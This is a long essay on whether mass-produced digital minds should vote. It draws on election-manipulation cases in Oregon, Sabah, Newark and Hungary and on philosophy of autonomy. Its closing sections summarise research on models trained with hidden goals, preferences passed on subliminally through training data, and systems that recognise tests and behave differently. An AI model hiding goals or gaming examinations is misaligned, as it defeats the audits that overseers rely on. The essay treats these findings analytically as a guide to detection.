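In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh founded a commune, Rajneeshpuram, on a ranch in Wasco County, Oregon. Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election* reports that from 1982 dozens of them moved into the nearby town of Antelope, where they outnumbered the few residents, took over the council and renamed the town Rajneesh. They then sought control of the county's governing commission. The county had about 12,000 registered voters, according to Offbeat Oregon, so a few dozen newcomers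 would not be enough.

On 6 September 1984 the commune announced Share-A-Home, a programme that offered homeless people from across the United States a free bus ride, a bed and meals. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* puts the cost at over $1 million and the number of guests at about 3,500 by mid-October. The commune delivered more than 3,000 voter registration cards to the county clerk, equal to a quarter of the existing roll.

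Much of this was lawful. American citizens may move to a new county and register there, and a federal court in New York ruled the same year that officials could not turn voters away for living on a park bench. But some guests said the commune withheld food and bedding from people who refused to register, and one said he was beaten. Commune members also sickened more than 700 people by poisoning salad bars in the county's largest town with salmonella, apparently as a rehearsal for keeping other voters home on election day.

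On 10 October the county clerk stopped registering voters, citing "the probability of voter fraud", and Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, ordered hearings for new applicants. Berns (1984) reported in *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* that Paulus planned to hire 50 lawyers to examine the applicants, who had to be adult citizens who had lived in Oregon for 20 days and meant to stay in the county. The courts had given little guidance on how to establish that intention, so her staff looked at where people slept, where they worked and whether they had taken part in the community. The hearings also covered Oregonians from elsewhere who had vowed to register in the county illegally and outvote the Rajneeshpuram commune. Only 19 of the first 174 hearing notices went to the commune.

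At the first hearing, on 23 October, officials accepted 14 of about 200 applicants. Nobody from the commune attended the second hearing. On election day 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none voted in the county, state or federal contests. By the end of the year nearly all the homeless guests had left. This suggests that the officials were mostly right about who meant to stay, although the guests also had less reason to stay once the plan had failed. Until then, Oregon had let people register on election day. The Bulletin's *Oregon election law’s Rajneeshee hangover* attributes the later 20-day registration deadline largely to this episode and calls it an unfortunate legacy.

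Oregon decided whether each applicant really lived in the county, but never whether one group may recruit a quarter of a county's voters. If the 3,000 had found jobs and settled down, Oregon would have let them vote, and the commune might have won the county. Most digital voters would easily pass this kind of residency test, since they do run where they say they run.

In Sabah, a Malaysian state on Borneo, critics have long claimed that government officials created voters under a scheme known as Project IC, giving identity cards to Filipino and Indonesian immigrants in return for votes for the ruling coalition. Malaysiakini's *Citizenship-for-votes probe stirs outrage* reports that Sabah's population rose from some 600,000 citizens in 1970 to more than three million, over twice the national growth rate. The opposition put the number of illegal cards at about 700,000. Many of the cards were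 genuine documents that officials had no right to issue, so a registrar who inspected one would have found nothing wrong with it.

A court examined part of this system after the 1999 state election, in which Chong Eng Leong, a surgeon, lost the Likas constituency to Yong Teck Lee, a former chief minister. In *Phantoms on the Roll in Sabah*, the judge, Muhammad Kamil, recorded that voters had lodged 4,585 objections to names on the roll, and that the election commission had told its officers to hear only those based on death or disqualification. One witness had received a list of 40,000 people with dubious cards and found 31,845 of the names on Sabah's 1998 rolls, 2,975 of them in Likas. In June 2001 the judge declared the Likas roll illegal and the election void. He found that people were selling identity cards for 300 ringgit each, but found no evidence of a conspiracy at the highest level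 of government.

The national government appointed a royal commission in 2012. It heard 211 witnesses, and the government published its report on 3 December 2014. The commission concluded that Project IC "more likely than not" existed and that senior registration officers had apparently followed orders from their political superiors (Malaysiakini, *Commission*). It relied on five former officers whom nobody had cross-examined. On the day of publication, the government's chief secretary told reporters instead that corrupt syndicates had acted for money and that the commission had raised no political issues (Malay Mail, 2014). Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister for much of the period, denied knowing of any such project. The commission named no culprit, because doing so was not in its terms of reference, and called the number of people wrongly on the roll "uncertain" (Anand, 2014, *The Sabah RCI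 report in a nutshell*).

After a nine-month inquiry, Malaysians still could not learn who had created the voters or how many there were. An inquiry into digital voters could leave the same questions unanswered unless someone had recorded who ordered each mind, who paid for it and when it first ran.

The city of Newark, Delaware, used to give each company that owned property a vote in its referendums. In 2018 one property manager reportedly cast 31 votes, each for a different company. This was legal, and setting up a company in Delaware takes about a day and costs little more than a hundred dollars. The city later changed its rules, which was easy because a company has no life of its own to protect and the people behind it can vote as residents. If digital voters have moral status, taking away their votes is much more serious.

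Hungary's case is the largest and best documented of the four. In 2010 the new government of Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, let ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries become citizens without moving to Hungary. Many were descended from people left outside the country when its borders changed in 1920. More than a million people had become citizens this way by the end of 2017. A second law let citizens with no Hungarian address vote by post for party lists. Hungarians working in London or Berlin who kept an address in Hungary had to vote in person at an embassy or consulate.

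All of this was lawful, and many democracies let citizens abroad vote. In 2014, at the first election under the new rules, about 128,000 people without a Hungarian address cast valid postal votes, and about 95% of them voted for Fidesz. Analysts generally attribute one of the party's seats to these votes. Fidesz won 133 of 199 seats, the minimum for the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the constitution alone.

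By 2026 Hungary had about 500,000 registered postal voters among more than eight million eligible voters, according to Political Capital (2026), a research institute in Budapest. ODIHR's *Előzetes megállapítások és következtetések* (2026), the preliminary report of the European election observers, reported doubts about the accuracy of the postal register and noted that third parties could collect and deliver ballots. Fidesz still lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 seats and ended Orbán's sixteen years in power, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026).

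### The removal test

Hungary counts its postal votes separately, so we can ask what would have happened without them. We can test a digital-majority election by asking the same about each creator's voters. Let *L* be the winner's lead, and suppose that, of the voters one creator added, *w* voted for the winner and *r* for the runner-up. Without them, the lead would be *L* − (*w* − *r*). The result depended on that one creator's voters if this figure is zero or negative, but not if it is positive.

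In the invented election, the winner leads by 10 million votes. The company's voters gave the winner 60 million votes and the runner-up none, so without them the winner would trail by 50 million.

Now take Hungary in 2026. Tisza won about 3.38 million list votes to 2.46 million for Fidesz, a lead of 920,000, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). Fidesz received 84.2% of the 336,000 votes cast by ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, or about 283,000. That leaves at most 53,000 for Tisza. Without these voters Tisza would have led by at least 1.15 million. (The article's next sentence credits Tisza with most of the postal vote, perhaps by confusion with Hungarians who voted at embassies. It makes no difference here: if all 336,000 had chosen Tisza, removing them would still leave it 584,000 ahead.)

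The 2014 election is harder to classify. Fidesz won about 2.26 million list votes and its nearest rival about 1.29 million, a lead of 970,000, so Orbán would have governed even without some 120,000 postal votes. But without the extra seat, he would have had 132 seats and could not have amended the constitution alone. A judge should therefore apply the test at every threshold that changes what the winner may do, as well as the one that decides who takes office.

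Digital voters might not vote in a separate batch, and the secret ballot would hide *w* and *r*. A judge could start from the worst case, in which everyone the creator added voted for the winner. If a firm made two million voters and the winner led by three million, the firm could not have decided the result, however its voters voted. If it made more than three million, the judge would have to estimate their votes, perhaps by comparing districts where many of them live with similar districts where few do.

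The Likas judge used a different approach. Yong's lawyer wrote in a letter to Malaysiakini (Sikayun (2001), in *For the record*) that the court had found the roll illegal but had not found that phantom voters won Yong the seat. This approach suits cases where the authorities kept the roll so poorly that nobody can count the voters who should not be on it. It does not help when every voter is properly registered, and those are the cases where a judge would need the removal test.

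### Allied firms and self-copying lineages

Suppose twelve firms make five million voters each, instead of one firm making 60 million, and the winner still leads by 10 million. Removing any one firm's voters leaves a lead of five million, so no single firm decided the result. Removing two firms' voters produces a tie, and removing three reverses the outcome. A company that expected a judge to use the test could divide the work among allied firms.

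A bidder may try to gain control of a company without triggering takeover rules by spreading its shares among allies, so company regulators add together the holdings of everyone acting in concert. An election court could likewise treat firms that share owners, money or a plan as one. Agreements between firms leave traces such as payments, contracts and messages, although the firms would have good reason to hide them.

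But the twelve firms may have no agreement. Each might independently create voters to help a party that promises cheap electricity for data centres. No single actor would then be to blame, even though the human voters would be as powerless as before. A judge who treated the firms as one actor merely because they wanted the same thing could overturn almost any election, since removing enough like-minded voters will reverse any result. For example, many winning parties would have lost without the votes of farmers, parents or people over sixty.

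A lineage can also grow with no outside creator. The lineage from the first section doubles every month and reaches 67 million after 26 months, but the original made only 26 of those copies itself, and no other member made more. If the judge removes only the voters each mind made directly, no mind is treated as controlling more than 26. If the judge instead attributes all 67 million to the original, it becomes responsible for votes that its copies' copies created, perhaps against its wishes, which is like treating a great-grandmother as the creator of her descendants' votes.

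Some human groups also grow faster than their neighbours. The Amish double about every twenty years, and nobody accuses them of attempting a takeover. A lineage that doubles every month would change a country before anyone could respond, but its growth might come from thousands of uncoordinated decisions to copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that, without regulation, the values of existing electorates would give way to whatever reproduces best in the very short run. That is a serious danger even if nobody intends it, but the removal test is designed to identify an actor who controls the supply of voters, not to detect unplanned growth. If members of the lineage had agreed to multiply to win, the judge could treat them like allied firms.

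### Governments also choose their voters

Every government influences who will vote in later elections by setting visa rules, deciding how long immigrants must wait for citizenship and paying parents to have children. It often has a fair idea of which party the new voters will support. A company accused of creating voters could ask why it alone is at fault.

The removal test can't be used to settle that, because it measures only how much a result depended on new voters, not whether they should have had the vote. In 1868 Ulysses Grant won the US popular vote by about 300,000. Historians often estimate that some 500,000 black men voted, most of whom a Republican Congress had recently enfranchised, and that nearly all of them chose Grant. On those figures, he would have lost the popular vote without them. But the new voters already lived under American law and had always been entitled to a say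 in it, so the injustice was in the earlier elections that excluded them.

If a result fails the removal test, the judge should next ask whether the new voters had a claim to vote before the creator acted. The former slaves clearly did. The homeless people in Oregon had a claim to vote somewhere, though perhaps not in Wasco County. The Hungarians abroad had a weaker claim than residents, since most live under another country's laws, but many had some connection to the state through family history. The company's 60 million minds had no prior claim, because they did not exist until the company made them.

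Ordinary immigration and family policy also changes the electorate slowly, and it gives a government little control over how the new voters vote. A baby born because of a child benefit can't vote for eighteen years, the minister who introduced the benefit doesn't choose the child's politics, and rivals have several elections in which to win office and change the policy. Immigrants usually arrive as adults with views of their own. A company that trains digital voters to have particular views faces none of these obstacles.

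These differences don't excuse every government. If the commission's account of Project IC is right, Malaysian officials handed out citizenship for votes. Orbán's government could defend non-resident citizenship on historical grounds, but it also made voting easier for the new citizens than for the emigrants it had less reason to trust. The objection is right that states create voters, so a neutral test has to apply to governments as well as companies.

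### Voters who did nothing wrong

Once the 60 million minds exist, they have their own claim to the vote. They live under the country's laws, they may pay its taxes, and none of them chose the company's purpose in making them. Removing them from the roll would penalize them for someone else's plan. Shulman and Bostrom propose a principle that supports the minds' claim: if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

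Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication. They argue that limits would weaken the incentive to make such copies and reduce the harm the copies do to everyone else's political position.

The first reason, deterrence, is the weaker of the two. Many countries once denied inheritance to children born outside marriage, partly to discourage their parents. The US Supreme Court held in 1972 that punishing the child was an unjust and ineffective way to deter the parent. A company might also not care what happened to its voters after the election, in which case threatening their rights would not deter it.

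The second reason, which holds even if no one is deterred, is that letting the copies vote at full strength would leave millions of other voters, who are also innocent, without any real influence. Either way, the company's act harms innocent voters. Courts already accept some harm of this kind. When Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the 2016 runoff, it threw out millions of honest ballots along with the mishandled ones. But those voters all lost the same thing and cast new ballots within months, so a permanent ban on one group would be much harder to defend.

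The same-rule check also supports delaying or reducing the votes of mass-produced minds, for instance by making copies share a vote for a time, but not excluding them permanently. If a human candidate made a million adult copies of himself a month before polling, most people would probably refuse to let them vote in that election. Far fewer would deny them the vote for life, especially after they had found work, made friends and perhaps come to dislike the candidate.

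However, the allowance covers only illegal replication. The company in the example obeyed the law, so if the human losers changed the rules after the count and struck its voters from the roll, they would be seizing power from a lawfully elected government. A legislature that wants to limit manufactured voters has to act before anyone makes them.

Punishing the creator and leaving the voters alone might seem fairer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might similarly have to penalize whoever made a group of minds that no personal threat could deter. Fines and prison work well against a creator whose party loses. If the party wins, the creator may soon have allies who control the prosecutors and the power to pardon, so a court would have to impose the penalty before the new government took office.

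Hungary's new government has so far treated its opponent's voters with some restraint. In July 2026 Magyar said there was no plan to end the voting rights of Hungarians beyond the borders (Maszol, *Magyar Péter*, 2026). The election office later proposed stricter conditions for postal voting (Gábor, *Teljesen átírná a választások szabályait egy új javaslat*, 2026). In late November Tisza said it wanted to abolish postal voting, though it had made no final decision (Portfolio, *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza*, 2026). Abolition would leave the legal right in place but make it harder to use for anyone who lives far from a polling station. Restraint is easier for Tisza because these voters did not cost it the election.

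### Quotas, waiting periods and release

A legislature could, in advance, limit how many voters anyone can create, make new voters wait before they can vote, or deny them the vote while their creator still controls them.

| Rule | Firm that starts a month before polling | Firm that starts six years before polling | Lineage that copies itself | Who goes without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota for each creator | Caps its new voters | Slows it down | Has little effect if each copy gets its own quota | Nobody, if creators obey |
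| Five-year waiting period | Keeps its voters out of this election | Has no effect | Delays each copy by five years | Every new mind, for five years |
| No vote while the creator keeps control | Forces it to release its voters first | Forces it to release its voters first | Has no effect if copies are free | Minds whose creators refuse to let go |

A quota on creation avoids the innocence objection because it prevents surplus voters from being created and takes nothing from existing voters. It can also apply to the whole country, so that it limits allied firms and self-copying lineages. If the law let the electoral roll grow by no more than 2% a year, a country with 50 million human voters would take 35 years to reach a digital majority, instead of 26 months, even if every new voter were digital.

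But somebody must hand out the permits, and a government could give them to friendly firms. In both Sabah and Hungary, the government either created the voters or was suspected of it. An auction would favour the rich, so a lottery run by an independent body may be the least bad choice.

Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest a digital inspector could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. The authorities could avoid most of these searches by checking quotas only at registration, but unlicensed minds would then exist without votes, and the innocence objection would apply again.

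Human elections already involve waiting periods. Oregon required 20 days' residence in 1984, and the United States generally requires permanent residents to wait five years before applying for citizenship. Courts have been suspicious of long waits for people who are already citizens. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down Tennessee's one-year residence requirement and indicated that 30 days was ample time to prevent fraud. Copies of an adult citizen could argue that they, like existing citizens, need no further preparation to vote.

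A company can wait out a five-year waiting period, and this might cost it nothing, since its minds could work during that time and earn enough to pay for their computing. Their loyalty would not necessarily weaken either. Fidesz's share of the vote among non-resident Hungarians fell only from about 95% in 2014 to 84% in 2026, although many of the 2026 voters were different people. A waiting period more reliably gives everyone else notice. If the public roll showed 60 million future voters from one company, others would have five years to investigate and change the law before any of them voted.

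The remaining rule would bar a mind from voting while its creator could pause it, delete it, retrain it or evict it from its hardware. It would have excluded Newark's companies, since one manager controlled all 31. A similar rule might also have helped the homeless people at Rajneeshpuram, who depended on the commune for food, shelter and a bus ticket home.

Barring controlled minds from voting has an ugly precedent, though. In the eighteenth century, the English jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications by arguing that very poor people had no will of their own, because others could tell them how to vote. Politicians used similar arguments to exclude servants and married women. These rules denied the vote to dependent people but not to those who dominated them. A company could likewise exploit a bar on controlled minds by keeping control of any mind that might vote against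 its interests.

The law could close that gap by requiring creators to let every mind capable of voting leave after a fixed period, with guaranteed access to hardware the creator did not own. A creator could then no longer punish a voter or replace one that changed its mind. But the law would not stop a creator from training 60 million minds to support its party, releasing them all on schedule and never contacting them again.

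## Judging whether voters' preferences are their own

The 60 million minds still vote for the company's party after their release, because the company trained them to want that party to win. The losing side will complain that one company's opinion has 60 million votes. The minds can reply that they know what they want, and that human opinions have causes too.

Both sides are arguing about autonomy, which means governing yourself by desires and values that are your own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns what people are able to do, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move them are authentic. The released minds are free, but whether they are autonomous depends on what makes a desire someone's own, which philosophers disagree about.

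### Approving of one's own desires

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at what people think of their own desires. According to course notes from Pomona College, he distinguished a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order volition, which is wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one you act on. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. When he takes the drug, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. He would take the drug even if he disliked the craving, but Frankfurt held that he still takes it "freely and of his own free will".

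On this account, a judge would ask whether a digital voter wants its loyalty to the party to decide its vote. That question would catch careless training, such as when a company trains only how the mind votes and leaves its other values alone. The mind might then choose a party whose policies it deplores, much like the unwilling addict.

A more careful company would also train digital voters to approve of the preferences it gave them. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulated human brain whose developer, OpenMind, keeps adjusting her until she holds the values it wants. The adjustments also make those values feel authentic to her, so if asked whether she wanted to act on them, she would sincerely say yes.

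Asking whether the approval is authentic raises the same problem again, because the company could have trained the approval too. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He wrote in 2002 that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that this person would be morally responsible for acting on it if the new desires fitted together with the rest of his mind. He may be right about responsibility, but an election is meant to measure what many people separately want. Voters can be fully answerable for their votes while the total still reflects what one company wanted.

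### Accepting how a desire arose

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman accepted that nobody is self-made and distinguished acceptable from unacceptable influence by how a desire developed. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's main condition, which is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Christman added that the lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and that the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

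To apply this test, an examiner could show a digital voter the record of its training and ask whether it accepts that training. Some voters might be horrified. Others would approve, and the examiner would have to decide how much weight to give their approval, since the company could have trained them to think well of their training. There may also have been no earlier self who could have resisted. If a voter favoured the party from its first moment, its answer about whether it would have accepted the process would depend on values that the process produced.

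Another difficulty, which Christman acknowledged, is that people can value something and hate how they came by it. Someone may love playing the piano and still resent the way they were taught. Likewise, it would be odd to attribute a digital voter's choice to the company if the voter despised the company's methods but concluded, after studying the alternatives, that the party deserved its vote.

The reflection condition is the most useful part of Christman's test, because a judge can check it without knowing what an imaginary earlier self would have said. OpenMind gives Emma a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. If a company did the same to its voters, their preferences would fail the test, however content the voters were.

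### Minds that someone designed in advance

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells a case of Alfred Mele's that philosophers use to test these accounts. Ann and Beth are graduate students. Ann is industrious, while Beth works less hard and is thriving in her own way. Then the dean hypnotises Beth, making her psychologically just like Ann in the relevant respects. Most people think that Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's isn't, even though the two now think much alike. If they are right, whether a preference is someone's own depends partly on how she came to have it.

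According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019), one explanation is that the manipulators altered Beth's character without her consent. That explanation applies to a digital mind whose earlier political views a company has overwritten, but not to one that had no earlier views.

In another of Mele's cases, the person has no earlier self. A goddess, Diana, assembles a human embryo because she wants the man it becomes, Ernie, to perform a particular act thirty years later, and she knows that he will. In Ernie's world, every event follows from earlier causes. He grows up normally, reflects on his values and approves of them. If his act is not his own because Diana planned it, we need to explain why an identical man, conceived in the ordinary way, would be any more autonomous. That man's act would also follow from causes that existed before his birth, and the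 only difference is that nobody arranged those causes to produce it.

That difference doesn't settle whether a preference is authentic, because parents also try to shape their children's preferences. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 81% of Republican-leaning parents and 89% of Democratic-leaning parents of American teenagers had a teenager who leaned the same way. Many of those parents had presumably hoped for this, and some had chosen a church or a school with it in mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any plausible account of basic autonomy, the kind that goes with equal political standing, must count most adults as autonomous. An account that treated preferences as authentic only if nobody designed them would fail that requirement.

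| Voter | Approves of the preference (Frankfurt) | Accepts how it arose (Christman) | Nobody designed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human from a loyal party family | Passes, if glad of the loyalty | Passes, if the upbringing allowed reflection | Fails, if the parents meant to pass on their politics |
| Mind that once held other views, which a company replaced | Passes, if the company also trained in approval | Fails, if the earlier mind would have resisted | Fails |
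| Mind that a company trained from the start to back its party | Passes, if the company also trained in approval | Passes, unless the training blocked reflection | Fails |
| Mind that a developer trained from the start to defer to humans | Passes, if the developer also trained in approval | Passes, unless the training blocked reflection | Fails |

Bales doubts that an outside cause, or even a designer, is enough to impair autonomy. He would not think himself less autonomous if a god had made him. He cares about whether the designer chose the being's goals to serve someone else. He suspects that a being can still be autonomous if its designer has the being's own flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. Most parents meet these conditions, but a company that trains voters to put its party in power does not, even if the voters enjoy their lives.

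In practice, training may be more like what the dean did than what Diana did. Bradley and Saad argue that a developer could not set an emulation's values at the outset and would have to cultivate them through long training. At first Emma is too disordered to have beliefs or desires. Later she thinks coherently, and when she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. A judge could therefore ask when a digital voter first became able to hold political views, and what the company changed after that.

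### Engineered consent

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be permissible to engineer new minds that reliably support certain rights and privileges for existing humans. They think the rights and privileges themselves could be defensible, since most people accept that society should protect minorities who are expensive to support (their examples include the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family). They are less sure about engineering minds to agree to them. Parents teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would be troubled by a proposal to instil that respect by editing sperm and eggs, because it would bypass the child's own mind completely.

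They see two differences in the digital case. Parents can leave the default of human reproduction alone, but a programmer has to choose some training objective and might as well choose one with good results. Also, an engineered human might have deeper inclinations that conflict with an implanted preference, while a digital mind could perhaps be more unified, or have the preference added gently enough to cause no inner conflict.

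The first difference gives a party only limited help, because a developer must choose some traits for a mind but doesn't have to choose which party it supports. The developer could train it to be honest and curious and let it form its own views on taxes. The second difference concerns the mind's well-being, but a contented voter could still be carrying out someone else's plan.

Bostrom and Shulman later wrote that designing AIs with specific motivations is not generally wrong, but that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests if someone engineered that consent. A company might do nothing wrong by making a mind that likes its party, but the mind's support would still be poor evidence that the party deserved to govern. Bradley and Saad add that engineered consent comes too late, because the mind could not have consented to the process that created it.

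The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose a Self-Respect Design Policy, which would require designers to give any AI that deserves human-grade moral consideration an appropriate sense of its own value. They also want such an AI to have time and opportunity to explore other values and perhaps adopt them. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to want to dive into the Sun for science, and which does so joyfully within days of waking. Second Probe ends up with the same wish, but only after a childhood among robots, years of school and a choice of career. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own because it had a real chance to choose differently.

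Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further and argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should tend to question its designers' values and be inclined to rebel against oppression. This offers a way to tell an independent vote from an engineered one, but humans may not want AIs with those tendencies. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, takes the opposite side and defends designing robots that want to serve. Petersen's position offers no way to tell the two kinds of vote apart, though it was never meant to.

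### Minds built to defer to humans

Suppose the government learns of the company's plan and orders 70 million minds of its own, which its engineers train to vote for whatever most humans prefer. The company's party then loses every election. The last two rows of the table show that these deferential minds do no better than the party loyalists on any of the three accounts, even though many humans would be relieved by the result and some would call it a victory for democracy.

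Digital minds that adopt their owner's political views may have even less claim to preferences of their own than minds trained to favour one party. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot butler that endorses whatever political views its owner holds, and switches parties when its owner does. A mind trained to favour one party at least has a fixed opinion, so it could come into conflict with the company that trained it if the company changed sides. On Bales's view, a being whose every goal derives from someone else's goals hardly governs itself.

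Shulman and Bostrom suggest that one way to protect humans and animals in the long run might be to create a supermajority of flourishing digital minds who want to uphold that protection and who design their successors to want it too. This majority would be as manufactured as the company's. Creating it might still be a good idea, because it could prevent a conflict that both populations would lose, and even Schwitzgebel would allow an exception to his policy if a single safe and obedient AI were the only way to save humanity. But these reasons for wanting the outcome don't make the votes more independent. A judge who discounts votes from the loyalists because a company trained them must also discount votes from minds designed to want to protect humans and animals.

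### How the law has judged dependent voters

Governments have often denied people the vote on the grounds that they lacked a will of their own. Blackstone defended property qualifications this way, and John Adams made a similar argument in 1776, writing that men without property would vote as some man of property told them to. Protecting voters was the remedy that eventually worked, as Britain did by introducing the secret ballot in 1872.

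Opponents of women's suffrage said that wives would merely give their husbands a second vote. In France, the lower house approved votes for women in 1919, but the Senate rejected the bill in 1922, partly because anticlerical senators feared that Catholic priests would tell women how to vote. French women did not gain the vote until 1944. In the elections that followed, they leaned further to the right than men, but millions of them voted for the left.

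It may sometimes be wrong to exclude voters even when they are correctly judged to be dependent. Bales discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill, a wife so devoted to serving her husband that she buys the clothes he likes and invites the guests he wants. Bales thinks her servility impairs her autonomy. It doesn't follow that she should lose her vote, and no democracy makes human voters prove that their opinions are their own. Bales's argument is about whether to create willing servants and doesn't address how to treat those who already exist.

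The law of undue influence punishes the person who exerts the influence, without excluding the voters who were influenced. In *Erlam v Rahman* (2015), four voters challenged the election of Lutfur Rahman as mayor of Tower Hamlets in east London. The judge, Richard Mawrey, found that Rahman or his agents had committed several offences, including bribery through council grants, postal vote fraud and false statements about his main rival. He rejected the claim that Rahman's supporters had intimidated voters at polling stations. But he found undue spiritual influence, because a Bengali newspaper had printed a letter shortly before the vote in which 101 Muslim clerics and scholars presented support for Rahman as a religious duty.

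Mawrey drew on nineteenth-century Irish cases about Catholic priests. He reasoned that a letter educated and politically experienced voters would dismiss might sway a traditional community that respected religious authority. His reasoning is uncomfortably close to what the French senators believed about women. A judge who assumes that a group is easily led will tend to find undue influence wherever that group votes together, and digital voters would be an obvious target.

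Mawrey's remedy was fairer than his reasoning. He voided the election and barred Rahman from office for five years, but every voter could vote again in a new election that June. Rahman won the mayoralty back in 2022. For digital voters, the equivalent would be to punish the company and set rules for how developers may train minds that will later vote. A new election would help less in the digital case, because the clerics, like the campaigners in Romania, were addressing people who already had views of their own and could hear other opinions before voting again.

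### Political preferences in language models

Language models are the closest thing to digital voters that anyone can study, and several research groups have asked them political questions. In *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), Faulborn and colleagues asked 11 models survey-style questions in many wordings and classified 88,110 answers. Models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than models without that training, but the measured leaning often changed with the wording.

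*IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2025) found more consistency. The team combined about 3,900 templates for writing tasks, such as a request for a blog post, with neutral, positive and negative wordings of 212 political issues, producing nearly 2.5 million prompts. Ten leading models had persistent slants on many issues. On a subset of issues that the team compared with US opinion, every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. The two studies are compatible, since a model can have a stable average leaning and still answer any one question differently when somebody rephrases it.

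People can also use prompts to shift a model's political answers deliberately. Bernardelle and colleagues, in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), had seven models answer a political questionnaire while playing invented characters. Adding an explicit ideological description to the characters shifted the answers, and the larger models shifted more. This may only mean that larger models are better at playing characters. An actor who plays a fascist hasn't changed their politics, but researchers find it much harder to say what a language model thinks when it isn't playing a part.

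In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for something more like an underlying set of values by making models choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether the choices fitted a single ranking. The choices of more capable models fitted better. The team then trained one model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced the model's political bias, including on questions not used in the training.

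So models may be acquiring more coherent preferences while remaining easy for their developers to retrain. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments with much stronger ones. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, writing in July 2026, judge that leading models already reason about moral cases more consistently than typical human subjects when the framing changes. A voter whose preferences change with every rewording hardly has preferences of its own, but preferences that never change may be either its own or the result of effective training by its developer.

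### Evidence a judge could use

Training records are the best place to start, because they can show what the company was trying to do. A judge would look for instructions that name a party, rewards for supporting it, and changes the company made after a mind had begun to form other views. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) suggests that access to a model's training data and inner workings makes hidden goals easier to find. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with that access succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

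Training records can also mislead, because data can pass on a preference it never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base. A company might pass on loyalty to a party in the same way, so a judge would need to know which model had produced the training data as well as what the data contained.

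The records should include the minds that never reached the electoral roll. Imagine that a company trains 120 million minds with open values and lets them think for themselves. Half come to favour its party, and the company deletes the rest. It has fixed the result as surely as if it had trained the voters to be loyal, and if such minds are people, it has also killed 60 million of them. Only a record of the deletions would reveal this, because each survivor reached its opinion freely and would pass any of the tests above.

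An independent examiner could also study whether voters' preferences stay stable after reflection. Voters who volunteered would read their own training records, hear the best arguments for rival parties and have time to think. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers can test an AI's commitments in ways they cannot test a human's, for example by placing it first in a majority and then in a minority to see whether it keeps to the same principles. They also warn that a sophisticated system may recognise a test and behave differently. A voter trained to protect its party would have a strong reason to give answers that satisfy the examiner.

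A more revealing test is whether digital voters ever oppose the company that created them. An examiner could give 1,000 digital volunteers two mock elections. In the first, the parties swap policies but keep their names. In the second, the parties stay as they are, but the company announces that it now supports the other side. If 900 volunteers stick with the same party name in the first election, they are loyal to a label, as many humans are. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found in experiments published in 2003 that American students judged a welfare policy largely by which party they thought supported it. If 900 switch sides with the company in the second election, that is much stronger evidence that their preferences are the company's rather than their own. Real elections offer similar evidence whenever a party proposes something that would hurt the company, such as a tax on data centres.

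Finally, the judge should ask whether the voters have had a real chance to change their minds. That requires several years away from the company's control, access to rival parties and no trained aversion to reconsidering. It would be unfair to demand that digital voters change their minds more often than humans do, and Pew found that only about one in ten American voters moved from one party to the other between 2018 and 2020. If the released minds switched at a similar rate, the losers would struggle to argue that the company was still choosing for them. If none of the 60 million had ever switched, the company would need to explain why.

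## Measuring how independently the votes were cast

Sixty million voters could each hold a preference that is truly their own and still all vote for the same party. The human losers would be suspicious, as people abroad are when a dictator claims 99% of the vote, but near-unanimous results are sometimes honest. In March 2013 the Falkland Islands held a referendum on whether to remain a British territory, and all but three of about 1,500 voters said yes. International observers found the vote free and fair. Argentina had invaded the islands in 1982, and nearly everyone there drew the same conclusion from the invasion.

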